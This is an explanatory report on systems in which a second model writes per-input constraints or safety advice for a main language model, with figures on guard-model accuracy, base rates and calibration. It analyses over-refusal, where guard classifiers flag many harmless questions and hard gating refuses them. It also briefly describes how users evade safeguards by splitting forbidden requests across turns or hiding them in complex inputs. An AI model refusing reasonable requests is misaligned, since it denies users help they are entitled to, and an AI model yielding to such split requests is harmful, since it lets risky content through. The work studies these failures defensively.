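# Steering a language model with constraints written by a second model

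## How a second model writes instructions for the first

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes how likely every possible next token is, given the text so far. People who build products on these models usually want the text to have certain attributes besides fluency, such as a warm tone, a reading level that suits a child, no insults, or some care around medical questions. Researchers call producing such text controllable generation. One way to do it is to have a second model read what the user typed and write a short instruction for that particular input, which the system adds to the text that the first model receives.

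The main model writes the answer the user sees. A second model, the constraint writer, gives it a constraint, which is a requirement on the answer written in ordinary language. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls the second model an advisor, and *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls it a guardian. Some systems also give each input a label for its type, such as "sensitive topic" or "needs caution", either before writing the constraint or together with it. This report calls that the input label.

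A prompt is the whole text that a model receives before it starts to answer. The system prompt is the part that the developer writes. It usually comes first, and users normally never see it. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of the wanted behaviour, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it uses scores. The model makes several attempts, a program or another model grades them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the systems described here, training usually changes the constraint writer's weights and leaves the main model's as they are.

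### One request, from question to answer

Zhuang and Sun (2025), in *PG-CE*, introduce their system with the question "How to lose weight quickly?". They worry that a user who is refused will turn to a worse source of advice, so they would rather have the model suggest a nutritionist and a sensible plan. PG-CE (Progressive Generation with Constraint Enhancement) predicts the type of the input, constructs a constraint, and has the main model generate an answer under that constraint.

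PG-CE first labels the request as one of four types: daily topics, sensitive topics, rule-violating requests or professional topics. The weight question is hard to label. It reads like a request for everyday advice, which PG-CE counts as a daily topic, but professional topics include medicine, and a person with an eating disorder might type the same five words. The label matters because each type has its own templates. Daily topics get light constraints, mostly basic safety limits and a reminder to stay on the subject, while professional topics get constraints that require professional standards and authoritative knowledge. Suppose the label is "daily topic".

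For life advice, the template asks for a friendly and supportive tone and for suggestions the user can act on, and it rules out value judgments and absolute conclusions. The constraint writer fills in named parts such as "topic", "key points" and "avoid". A constraint for the weight question might then look like this (the wording is an illustration, not output from PG-CE):

> Topic: losing weight safely. Tone: friendly and supportive. Key points: practical steps on food, exercise and sleep; suggest a doctor or dietitian before any strict diet. Avoid: promises of a fixed result by a fixed date; remarks that judge the user's body.

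The mention of a dietitian comes from Zhuang and Sun's account of a good answer, since the life-advice template has no such item. The system now joins the constraint to the question. The prompt below is also an illustration, and its layout loosely follows one that Asawa and colleagues print for a different task:

> You are a helpful assistant. Answer the question and take the guidance into account.
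>
> Question: How to lose weight quickly?
>
> Guidance for this answer: (the constraint above, in full)
>
> Write an answer that fits the guidance.

The opening line is the system prompt, which is the same for every user, while the guidance changes with every input. The user sees only the answer.

A one-sentence refusal to help with rapid weight loss would be safe in a narrow sense but of no use to the person asking. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), makes the same point with the input "His child is really stupid." The reply "I can't answer" does no harm, but a reply that objects to the insult and offers to look for the underlying problem is more helpful.

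The unguided reply is harder to predict because it depends on the main model. A weak model, or one with little safety training, might produce a list of crash diets and a promise of losing five kilos in a week. A good current assistant would probably recommend moderate changes and a visit to the doctor even without the constraint, which would then add little to this answer.

With the constraint in place, the reply should open kindly and offer a few manageable steps, such as regular meals, daily walking and enough sleep. It should also say that results vary from person to person and advise anyone planning a strict diet to consult a professional first. The main model may still disregard the constraint, because it is only more text in the prompt.

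Liang and colleagues call control explicit when someone states the requirement in the prompt, for example by asking for a humorous tone, and implicit when the text has to meet a standard that nobody mentioned, such as being inoffensive. The person who asked about weight loss did not ask for caution, so that requirement was implicit. The constraint writer makes it explicit, in words that a developer can read and log.

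### Conditions on the input, constraints on the output

Papers on text generation use "condition" and "constraint" almost interchangeably, but Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, separate them. For a task that turns an input X into an output X′, a condition is a testable statement about X, and a constraint is a testable statement about X′. "The message asks about health" is a condition, which the system can check before the main model starts generating. "The answer promises no fixed result" is a constraint, which can be checked only once the answer is finished. A topic label records a condition, and the constraint writer has to work out from it what should be true of the answer.

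"Testable" constraints differ in how easily they can be checked. Gârbacea and Mei group constraints into types, including lexical constraints (certain words must appear), format constraints (length, number of sentences) and semantic constraints (topic, sentiment, absence of toxicity). A text search can check whether the weight-loss answer contains the word "dietitian", and a word count can check whether it stays under 200 words. A human or machine judge has to decide whether it is friendly and supportive, and judges disagree. Gârbacea and Mei add that it is often possible to check whether an answer satisfies a constraint but not to measure how well. This makes adherence, the degree to which an answer satisfies its constraint, hard to measure for tone and caution, which are mostly matters of degree.

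The same survey divides generation methods into hard-constrained and soft-constrained ones. Under a hard constraint, the method excludes every sentence that fails the test. Under a soft constraint the output only has to be related in meaning to what the constraint asks for, and some requirements may get lost along the way, particularly when there are several that have little to do with each other. A written constraint in a prompt is much closer to the soft kind, and a little notation shows why. Write x for the user's input, c for the constraint and y for the answer, whose tokens are y₁, y₂ and so on. The constraint writer g computes c from x, and the main model then generates the answer with probability

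p(y | x, c) = ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x, c).

The constraint appears in every factor, so it can influence every token of the answer. But it only changes how likely each token is, and nothing in the formula sets the probability of a non-compliant answer to zero.

### Other ways to control a model

Conditioning a language model on a control input c predates two-model systems. In *CTRL* (2019), Keskar and colleagues trained a language model on text that began with a control code, so that the model learned which kind of writing goes with each code. The model had 1.6 billion parameters and around 50 codes. To get a favourable review, a user would supply the code "Reviews" and a high rating. The drawback is that the list of codes is fixed once training ends. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) compared its method with CTRL on seven topics, and CTRL had no matching code for two of them, "Military"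 and "Space".

*Plug and Play Language Models* presents a method for steering a trained model while it generates text, without retraining it. A small classifier that recognises a topic or sentiment supplies gradients that nudge the main model's internal activations toward the wanted attribute, which shifts the probabilities of the next tokens. Such methods need access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model over the internet generally do not give. According to *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), control during generation can also make the text worse and slower to produce, and a new kind of constraint may require a new classifier.

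Fine-tuning the main model on text in the desired style is the most direct remedy for anyone who has the weights, and it now takes less computation. *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models* (2025) describes LoRA, which trains small matrices added to each layer instead of the full set of weights, and prefix-tuning, which learns a string of numerical vectors to put before the input and updates only about 0.1% of the parameters. Zhou and colleagues used fine-tuning to teach a model to follow written constraints in general. They took ordinary sentences, automatically identified constraints that each one satisfied, put those constraints into words ("Write something with positive sentiment"), and trained the model on the pairs. The model learned to follow even some kinds of constraint that were not in its training data. The main model needs this ability if a second model is to steer it with written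 constraints.

The simplest option is a static prompt, one fixed set of instructions for every input. For example, a developer could put "be supportive, promise nothing, recommend a professional" into the system prompt. Those instructions would suit the weight question but not a question about sorting a list in Python, where there is no reason to recommend a professional. The developer can add exceptions, but must still write them before knowing what the next user will ask. According to *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models*, prompts of this kind can work well but are brittle, and models sometimes ignore or override them.

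Using a constraint writer is a form of prompting in which the prompt varies with the input. As with any prompt, the main model may not comply. The method also resembles fine-tuning in that someone has to train the second model. Zhuang and Sun list PG-CE among the fine-tuning approaches in their comparison with other methods.

### The four main systems

PG-CE is one of four systems that supply most of the evidence on this design, and they differ more than their common outline suggests.

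The oldest is Canary, which Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) built in *ProsocialDialog* for conversations in which the user has said something harmful or worrying. Canary reads the dialogue and generates a single string that contains a safety label and, unless the label is "casual", one or more rules-of-thumb. A rule-of-thumb is a one-sentence social norm such as "You should look out for others." For a prank call to the emergency services, the string would be a marker for "needs caution" followed by "It is wrong to call 911 just for fun." To steer GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the researchers put the rule before the dialogue, in a sentence that describes the next speaker as "trying to gently explain" it. The paper also introduces Prost, a dialogue model that the researchers trained on their own collection of conversations. Neither version of Prost has a separate constraint writer. One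 generates a rule-of-thumb and then the reply, and the other generates only the reply.

Advisor Models, a system by Asawa and colleagues, does not use a label. A small model reads the task and writes free-form advice on it. Reinforcement learning trains the small model, using a score for the main model's final output as the reward. The researchers want to improve and personalise commercial models whose weights they cannot change, rather than make them safer. Their tasks range from tax calculations to book reviews of a particular user's preferred length.

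Huang and colleagues start instead from safety filters. Usually, a classifier flags risky inputs and the system answers them with a fixed refusal. They call this hard gating. They propose soft gating, in which the guardian labels the input harmful or harmless and writes a short explanation, and the main model answers with that explanation in its prompt. Plainly harmless inputs pass through unchanged. Other harmless inputs get an explanation too, for instance when typos and slang might confuse the main model, or when the question asks for something that a language model cannot honestly claim to know or do. The paper's text places the explanation before the user's query, but the template in its appendix places it after.

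| System | What it classifies | What it writes | Where the text goes | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG-CE (Zhuang and Sun) | The input, into four types of topic or request | Tone, key points and things to avoid | In the prompt, with the user's input | Safe answers that remain useful |
| Canary and Prost (Kim and colleagues) | The dialogue, by how much care or human help it needs | Rules-of-thumb | Canary's rule goes before the dialogue; one version of Prost generates its own before the reply | Replies that steer a user away from harmful behaviour |
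| Advisor Models (Asawa and colleagues) | Nothing | Free-form advice on the task | After the task, under its own heading, in the review-writing prompt | Better and more personal output from models with closed weights |
| Guardian-as-an-Advisor (Huang and colleagues) | The input, as harmful or harmless | A short explanation of the concern | After the query in the printed template, before it in the paper's description | Caution without automatic refusal |

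## Why the task is split into steps, and what splitting costs

A main model on its own goes straight from the input x to the answer y. A system with a constraint writer gets there by way of a label l and a constraint c, so the probability of an answer is a sum over all the routes that lead to it:

p(y | x) = Σₗ Σ_c p(l | x) · p(c | x, l) · p(y | x, c).

The three factors come from the classifier, the constraint writer and the main model, in that order. Zhuang and Sun use the second to train PG-CE's constraint writer, which predicts each piece of the constraint from the input, the label and the pieces it has already written. In each run, a system normally uses only one label and one constraint, and the sum describes what happens over many runs.

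In an example with invented numbers, the classifier labels the weight-loss question "daily topic" 80% of the time and "professional topic" 20% of the time, and each label leads to one fixed constraint. The main model recommends a doctor in 60% of its answers under the first constraint and in 95% under the second. Overall, it recommends a doctor in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 67% of answers, which is all the developer would see with a single model. Because the task is split, the developer can also see that the daily-topic route accounts for 32 of the 33 percentage points of answers that don't recommend a doctor, and so knows which constraint to rewrite.

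The last factor contains no l. The chain rule of probability would give p(y | x, l, c), so dropping l assumes that the label affects the answer only through the constraint. PG-CE fits this assumption, because its label only determines what the constraint writer produces. The guardian system fits less well, because Huang and colleagues' prompt formula includes the risk label next to the explanation. The equation still holds if we count the label as part of c, but then we can't tell whether the main model reacted to the explanation or just to the word "harmful". Hard gating violates the assumption, because the label alone triggers the refusal.

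### The arguments for splitting

Wang, Jojic and colleagues divided the work into "empirically easier sub-problems" in *Steering Output Style and Topic in Neural Response Generation* (2017). They had 46 million Twitter conversations for teaching a model to reply, but only thousands of sentences in a style such as that of the Star Wars scripts. In one of their methods, they trained a separate language model on the small collection and multiplied its word probabilities by those of the conversation model, so each model could learn from the data available for its part of the task.

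Norms also change, and retraining the main model every time is expensive. Kim and colleagues say they kept Canary separate from the dialogue model for this reason, so that developers can update Canary alone when social norms or safety criteria change. Their main experiments do not test such an update. Developers can also change a norm by editing a static prompt, so the argument for a separate model is strongest when there are too many norms to list. The ProsocialDialog dataset, for example, contains 160,295 different rules-of-thumb, too many to put in a system prompt.

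However, an advisor trained with one main model can be less precise when used with another. Asawa and colleagues trained advisors with GPT-4o mini as the main model, then used them with GPT-5. The advice still personalised GPT-5's output, but less precisely on two of the three tasks. The researchers attributed this to the advisors having adapted to GPT-4o mini.

Another argument for splitting the task is that a person can read the constraint and correct it. Kim and colleagues' comparison of Prost's replies with human replies suggests how much a correction could help. They used F1, which measures shared words on a scale from 0 to 100. Prost's replies scored 30.30 without a rule-of-thumb, 31.13 with a rule Prost had generated, and 32.78 with the human writer's own rule. Better rules therefore brought the replies closer to the human ones, and Prost's rules achieved about a third of the gain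 that the human rules did. The comparison somewhat favours the human rule, because the writer had based the human reply on it.

A readable constraint shows what the main model received, which may differ from what it used. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) studied models that write a plan before they generate an image. Cutting the plan at the text encoder's maximum length left 272 of 286 images byte-for-byte identical, although anyone reading the full plan would have thought that the rest of it mattered.

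A constraint writer can also steer a main model whose weights are closed. For example, a Qwen advisor with only 7 billion parameters personalised GPT-5's output. This is a weaker reason to split the task when the developer has the weights, because training the main model directly then works better. It cannot justify the split in PG-CE's experiments, where all the main models were GPT-2 or Llama models with downloadable weights.

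The best evidence that instructions should fit each input comes from Asawa and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o mini a static prompt listing every user's exact preferences and found that a trained advisor still did better on their personalisation tasks. The main model had the necessary information in both cases, so the advisor helped by picking out the relevant part and phrasing it well. But the review tasks had only five users, and the preferences were about things like length and reading level, so caution around a medical question may work differently.

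### Whether an extra step helps

Kim and colleagues built both versions of Prost, rule-first and reply-only, on the same base model. Human judges on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared the two versions' replies on 400 test examples and could call a tie.

| Judges preferred, in % | Rule first | Reply only | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 29.6 | 21.9 | 48.3 |
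| Prosocial | 17.1 | 12.9 | 69.8 |
| Engaged | 16.4 | 12.7 | 70.7 |
| Coherent | 15.6 | 12.7 | 71.6 |
| Respectful | 9.7 | 10.9 | 79.3 |

If each example counts as one judgement, the overall result is about 118 wins to 88, and chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. On prosociality, which the rules were supposed to improve, the result is about 68 to 52, and chance would produce that gap about one time in six. This is a small advantage for writing a rule first, but it isn't evidence for using a separate constraint writer, because the same model wrote the rule and the reply. Kim and colleagues compare the method to chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

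In a test on offensive Reddit comments, the rule-first version disagreed with the comment in 38.7% of cases, compared with 14.8% for the reply-only version. But an automatic classifier also labeled more of the rule-first replies offensive, 19.3% compared with 6.0%. Kim and colleagues suspect that the classifier mislabeled replies that repeat an insult to reject it. They found negations in 88% of the rule-first replies and 72% of the others, which fits their explanation but doesn't show how many of the flagged replies were harmless.

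Splitting made a much bigger difference in an older task. In *Neural data-to-text generation*, Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of turning database facts, such as a singer's birthplace and occupation, into sentences. The pipeline put the facts in order, divided them into sentences, chose the wording, chose names or pronouns, and then inflected the verbs. The end-to-end system did everything in one step. They built each system twice, once with a GRU (an older neural network design that reads its input word by word) and once with a Transformer.

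They scored the texts with BLEU, another measure of overlap with human writing. On subject areas that the training data covered, the two designs had similar scores: 56.35 for the Transformer pipeline and 50.79 for the end-to-end Transformer, and 55.75 for the GRU pipeline and 57.20 for the end-to-end GRU. On new subject areas, the pipelines scored about 39 and the end-to-end models about 6. One end-to-end model, given facts about a Swedish songwriter, wrote about a test pilot born in Dallas.

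That gap is hard to generalize to current systems. The pipeline had human-annotated training data for every intermediate step, and it fell back on simple rules for unfamiliar names and for dates. Its advantage was also smaller in human ratings than in BLEU scores, and on new subject areas raters scored the Transformer pipeline slightly below its end-to-end counterpart. These were also small networks trained for one task. A large language model trained on much of the internet can still perform well on new subjects, so it has less to gain from splitting the task into steps.

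### Whether the extra step needs a second model

Many current main models reason in text before they answer, which means that they could write their own constraints. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single model should do at least as well as several models that pass messages. They rely on the data processing inequality, a theorem according to which processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let Y be the correct answer, K everything in the single model's context, and M = g(K) the message that one model computes from K and sends to another. Then

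I(Y; K) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The best possible predictor that sees K therefore makes no more errors than the best one that sees only M. The proof is simple: whoever has K can compute M and then do whatever the second model would have done with it.

A constraint writer is a milder case, because the main model sees the user's input as well as the constraint and so loses no information. A constraint computed from the input alone adds no information to that input, but it can still help because the theorem applies to the best possible predictor, and real main models fall short of that. For example, an advisor may have learned from its rewards that a certain user likes 50-word reviews, and this fact is stored in its weights but is in neither the prompt nor the main model.

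*PACE* (2026) gives two conditions for the bound to hold in practice. The total number of reasoning tokens has to stay the same, and the single model's reasoning must not get worse as its context grows. Adding a constraint writer usually adds computation, so the first condition fails, though the added delay can be small. Huang and colleagues measured a delay of 2% to 3% when one input in a thousand was harmful, and of 8% to 10% when one in ten was. Their guardian is fast, and in that test only harmful inputs needed a second pass through the main model.

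Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on four models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families, using questions that require several facts in a chain. With 1,000 tokens for thinking, a single model answered 41.8% correctly on average, and a planner followed by a series of workers answered 37.9%. The planner and workers did better than the single model when there were only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning. In a test on one Qwen3 model, the planner and workers also did better when the researchers replaced 70% of the context with mask symbols or random words. The single model stayed ahead when the researchers added irrelevant sentences. The questions were factual and had short answers, and Tran and Kiela explicitly leave safety constraints out of scope.

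Two studies of writing are more relevant to tone and style. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write very long texts, with and without a thinking phase. The thinking version scored lower on writing quality at first but higher by the end of training. *R2-Write* (2026) reports only modest gains from reasoning on open-ended writing. Reasoning models check their answers and fix mistakes on maths problems, but on writing tasks they mostly set subgoals and hardly check anything. If that holds generally, a reasoning model already does the planning that a constraint writer would do for it, but it rarely compares the draft with the plan. Writing a constraint in advance doesn't add that comparison.

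The nearest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Huang and colleagues that compared GPT-4o mini's answers with and without advice from different sources. On inputs with typos and other noise, its own advice made its answers slightly worse, with the advised answers winning 46.1% of comparisons and losing 52.2%. Advice from the larger GPT-4o made them worse still, with 39.5% wins and 59.1% losses. Advice from the trained guardian improved them, with 63.1% wins and 34.3% losses. On questions that test honesty about a model's limits, advice from all three sources helped, and GPT-4o mini's own advice (64.0% wins) helped almost as much as the guardian's (68.8%).

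The guardian's lead probably comes from its training, which included noisy inputs and honesty questions. A copy of GPT-4o mini trained on the same data might have done equally well. Zhuang and Sun also don't establish whether splitting the task helps, because they report no version of PG-CE in which the main model writes its own constraint and no version without the label.

### What errors cost

Every added step can fail. Suppose, with invented rates, that the classifier labels 95% of inputs correctly, the constraint writer then produces a suitable constraint 95% of the time, and the main model follows a suitable constraint 90% of the time. All three steps succeed for about 81% of inputs (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90), so about 19% fail at some step, even though no single step fails more than 10% of the time.

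The product of the steps' success rates is exact if each rate refers only to inputs that the earlier steps handled correctly. If the rates come from separate tests, multiplying them assumes that failures are independent, which they usually won't be. A request full of slang with a concealed purpose can mislead the classifier, the constraint writer and the main model alike. The system succeeds on 90% of inputs if the failures overlap as much as possible and on 80% if they never overlap, so 81% is close to the worst case. Overlap raises the overall success rate, but it also concentrates failures on the difficult inputs, where a developer may most want the constraint to work.

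Multiplying the steps' success rates also counts an answer as failed if any step goes wrong. In the pipeline of Castro Ferreira and colleagues, the GRU matched a human ordering of the facts in only 10% of cases on new subject areas, and a human division into sentences in 13%, which multiply to about 1%. Yet human raters gave the finished texts 4.67 out of 7 for how well they expressed the facts, presumably because a text can express the facts correctly in an unexpected order. A weight-loss question mislabeled "professional topic" instead of "daily topic" might likewise still get a usable constraint.

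The main model can also recover by ignoring a bad constraint, but the same freedom lets it ignore a good one. A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Let q be the share of inputs that get a good constraint, a the share of constraints that the main model follows, and b the share of inputs that it would have answered well without any constraint. Assume that these are independent, that following a good constraint always produces a good answer, and that following a bad one never does. The share of good answers is then

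aq + (1 − a)b = b + a(q − b).

The constraint writer helps only if its constraints are right more often (q) than the unaided main model is (b). The more often the main model obeys the constraints (a), the larger the gain or loss. With the invented rates from above, q is about 0.90 and a is 0.90, so a main model that answers 80% of inputs well unaided would rise to 89%, and one that answers 95% well would fall to 91%. A main model that could tell good constraints from bad ones would do better, but it would need some of the judgement that the constraint writer was supposed to supply.

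Asawa and colleagues observed this loss in practice. On a set of 25 tax problems, GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% of answers right alone, 52.0% with advice from an untrained advisor, and 76.8% once the advisor was trained. The untrained advisor lowered accuracy even though the main model had first drafted its own answer and the advisor had only commented on the draft, an arrangement the researchers recommend partly as protection against harmful advice. On MATH-500, a set of standard maths problems, even a trained advisor did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's results. The researchers' explanation is that the advisor had no useful information to add there.

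## Classifying the input

Three of the four main systems label the input before they write any guidance, so a wrong label can lead to a bad constraint. The systems also use different kinds of labels.

### Three sets of labels

PG-CE sorts inputs into four types using different criteria, so the types can overlap. "Professional" describes the subject, "rule-violating" describes what the user wants done, and "sensitive" describes how people are likely to react. For example, Zhuang and Sun took questions about political stances from a dataset of controversial topics, so they presumably count as sensitive topics, which get constraints requiring neutrality and several perspectives. But politics also has a template under professional topics, which requires quotations from official policy texts. A question about a new immigration law could get either constraint, and the two answers would read quite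 differently.

The labels in ProsocialDialog describe how to reply to a message. "Casual" means that the reply needs no special care, and "needs caution" covers rude, biased, unethical or somewhat dangerous messages. "Needs intervention" is for emergencies, illness and threats of violence, where the user should hear from a human. Kim and colleagues chose this scheme because labeling content as "unsafe" can stigmatize people who are only talking about a minority identity. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports an example of this problem. Two of the language models tested as content moderators, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents.

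Huang and colleagues use only two labels, "harmful" and "harmless", and leave the details to the explanation, where one sentence might cover both a privacy leak and possible misinformation. Harmless inputs that call for advice about noise or honesty get an extra mark, so in practice there are four outcomes.

### Requests that fit more than one label

Suppose someone writes that their elderly father refuses his heart pills, and asks whether it is safe and legal to crush them into his food. The question is about medicine and law, which are professional topics. It is also an everyday family problem, and giving him drugs without his consent might count as rule-violating. A classifier that must choose one type could give "professional" a probability of 45% and "rule-violating" 40%. A slight rewording could reverse the order and select a different template, and either way the system drops the concerns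 that belong to the other label. Zhuang and Sun mention users who mix a rule-violating request into a complicated input to get past a model's safety mechanisms.

One solution is to allow several labels at once. Four types give 15 possible combinations, and someone has to decide what happens when two templates conflict. Huang and colleagues consider many independent labels as brittle as a single one, so they moved the detail into the explanation, where naming two risks is as easy as naming one. But a program can't easily act on a sentence. A message from a suicidal user and a request for bomb-making instructions might both get the label "harmful", and a system that should send the first user to a human would have to use the explanation to distinguish the two cases.

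ProsocialDialog's labels work better for mixed inputs because they are ranked by seriousness. If one part of the pill question is casual and another needs caution, the whole reply needs caution. PG-CE's types have no such ranking, since a professional topic is neither more nor less serious than a sensitive one.

### How far people agree on the label

Kim and colleagues had three annotators label each dialogue context and combined the votes into one of five labels. A single vote for "needs intervention" was enough for that label, because missing an emergency could be disastrous. "Casual" required all three votes. In the remaining cases, one, two or three votes for caution gave "possibly needs caution", "probably needs caution" and "needs caution", respectively. These rules favor the more serious labels. For example, if each annotator independently had a 10% chance of voting for intervention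 on a borderline message, the message would get that label 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³).

To measure agreement, they used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often annotators disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled at random. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and chance gives 0. The annotators reached 0.49, so they disagreed about half as often as chance would predict. If 45% of all votes were for casual, 45% for caution and 10% for intervention, and every disagreement counted the same, two random votes would differ 58.5% of the time. An alpha of 0.49 would then mean that two annotators differed on about 30% of contexts.

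Kim and colleagues call this good agreement, which may be fair for a question as subjective as whether a remark is rude. But it limits any classifier's accuracy, because the final label depends partly on which three people voted. If each annotator is equally likely to call a message casual or in need of caution, the probability of exactly one vote for caution is 3/8, and so is the probability of exactly two. Even a perfect classifier would then predict the final label correctly only 37.5% of the time. The votes also reflect a particular group, since the annotators all lived in the US or Canada and 62% of those who answered a survey leaned liberal.

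Huang and colleagues report far higher agreement. Two reviewers checked 128 items from their dataset, and one agreed with the existing label on all of them, the other on 127. But confirming a label is easier than choosing one, and much of the dataset comes from collections of obviously harmful or harmless prompts, such as jailbreak prompts (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) and maths problems. The result therefore doesn't show that harm is easier to judge than the need for caution.

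### Accuracy on test sets

Canary predicted the safety label correctly for 77.1% of the ProsocialDialog test data. BERT, a 2018 language model that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned, reached 72.8%. The difference seems to come from Canary's earlier training. T5, the model Canary is built on, reached 73.4% without extra preparation. Two versions of Canary first trained on collections of social norms reached 73.1% and 74.0%. Only the version that started from Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million everyday moral judgements, reached 77.1%. Kim and colleagues note that Canary sometimes labels casual conversation as needing caution or intervention.

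Huang and colleagues tested their guardian, GuardAdvisor, on 3,063 harmful and 5,711 harmless inputs. They compared it with two OpenAI models and with four guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text.

| Model | Harmless inputs correct, % | Harmful inputs correct, % | Explanation also had to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3 | 57.08 | 96.09 | No |
| Llama-Guard-4 | 64.35 | 94.21 | No |
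| WildGuard | 91.67 | 89.06 | No |
| Granite-Guardian | 92.07 | 89.06 | No |
| GPT-4o | 95.41 | 87.39 | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.26 | 80.06 | Yes |
| GuardAdvisor | 95.08 | 85.95 | Yes |

The last three rows are not directly comparable with the others. GuardAdvisor and the OpenAI models had to write an explanation, and an answer counted as correct only if a judge model found the label right and the explanation consistent with it. The guard models only had to get the label right. GuardAdvisor's accuracy on the label alone must therefore be at least as high as the table shows.

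The choice of test data could favour either WildGuard or GuardAdvisor. WildGuard's own test set supplied 1,725 of the harmless inputs. Another 1,700 test honesty or robustness to noise and come from sources also used to train GuardAdvisor, though Huang and colleagues kept the training and test items separate.

### When risky requests are rare

On a live service, most requests are harmless, and this changes what a flag means. Assume that 1% of requests are risky and that WildGuard's rates from the table hold. Of 10,000 requests, 100 are risky, and WildGuard flags about 89 of them. It also flags 8.33% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is about 825. The probability that a flagged request is really risky is

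P(risky | flag) = 89 / (89 + 825) ≈ 0.097,

so only about one flag in ten is right. With GuardAdvisor's rates it would be about one in seven, and with Llama-Guard-3's about one in 45.

These rates may not hold on live traffic. Test sets contain many difficult cases, while many real requests are simple ones, such as how to sort a list in Python, so false flags could be rarer in practice. But for half of WildGuard's flags to be right, its false-flag rate would have to fall from 8.3% to 0.9%. Error rates also vary widely between test sets, as does which kind of error is more common. On Huang and colleagues' data, Llama-Guard-3 missed 4% of harmful inputs and flagged 43% of harmless ones. Hu ran the 8-billion-parameter version of the same model on about 1,200 items from six other safety benchmarks, where it missed 34.5% of the harmful items and flagged less than a third of the harmless ones.

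Whether one right flag in ten is good enough depends on what the flag does. With WildGuard's rates, each risky request caught comes with about nine false flags. Under hard gating, those are nine people whose reasonable questions get a refusal. When the flag only adds advice, they still get an answer, perhaps with a warning they didn't need. Hu gives a formula for the average cost per request that makes the trade-off explicit:

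R = (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss.

Here π is the share of requests that are risky, FA and Miss are the rates of false flags and misses, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false flag. With λ = 1 and π = 1%, WildGuard's rates give an expected loss of about 0.084, compared with 0.01 for flagging nothing. The filter does better than flagging nothing when a miss is more than about nine times as bad as a false flag.

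Making false flags less harmful raises λ, so a system that gives advice can use a more suspicious classifier than one that blocks, but only up to a point. In 10,000 requests, replacing WildGuard with Llama-Guard-3 would catch seven more risky ones and add more than 3,400 false flags, or nearly 500 for each extra catch. Catching a risky request is also less useful when it only triggers advice, because the main model may still answer badly.

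### Using the classifier's confidence

A classifier usually computes a probability before it gives a label, and a system could use that probability to decide how strong the constraint should be. It might add nothing below 5%, a light reminder from 5% to 50%, and a firm warning above that. For this to work, the probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that of the inputs the classifier gives a 70% chance of harm, about 70% are harmful.

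Hu measured calibration for four guard models and six general-purpose models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 20 percentage points for the general-purpose models and 13 for the guards, excluding benchmarks that overlapped with a guard's training data. All six general-purpose models were overconfident.

Temperature scaling reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It takes the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to "flag", divides it by a constant T, and converts the result back to a probability. The best T for Llama-3.1-8B was 9.0, which turns a confidence of 99% into 62%. Dividing by a positive T never moves a probability across 50%, so the labels don't change, and Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of harmless items after the correction.

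Half of Hu's items were harmful, and a probability calibrated on such a set is far too high in live use where only 1% of requests are harmful. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 on the balanced set. Lowering the harmful share to 1% divides those odds by 99, which leaves a probability of about 8%, assuming that harmful and harmless requests otherwise look the same as in the test. A developer who sets thresholds from a balanced benchmark without this adjustment would attach firm warnings to many ordinary questions.

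### Classifying a whole conversation

A classifier that reads only the latest message can't use earlier messages that change how a question should be classified. For example, "How to lose weight quickly?" looks like a daily topic on its own, but it looks different if the same user said two messages earlier that she weighs 45 kilos and her parents are worried about her eating.

ProsocialDialog's annotators judged messages in context, and the labels change as the dialogues go on. In one example, a user who wants to set off a fire alarm as a prank gets "needs caution", then "casual" after backing down in the face of some criticism. Some dialogues that begin casually end in "needs intervention". Kim and colleagues found none that went the other way, but only because they had told the annotators that a chatbot can't resolve an emergency.

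*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) studies conversations in which every message looks acceptable but harm builds up over several turns. For example, a user might split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions. The paper's classifier tracks how far the conversation has drifted from its opening, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the main model has become less likely to refuse.

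The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3-1B, a small guard that read the full conversation, had an AUROC close to 1 on synthetic conversations. On conversations with attacks written by humans, it fell to 0.695, while another small guard, Qwen3Guard, reached 0.997 and the paper's own classifier 0.919. So reading the full conversation is not enough if a guard hasn't learned to recognize the attacks in it.

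The 750 harmful conversations in the human-written test came from one collection and the 222 harmless ones from another, so a classifier could score well partly by recognising the collection. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme version of this problem in CoSafe, an existing dataset, where counting the user messages gave a perfect score because every harmful conversation had three and every harmless one had one.

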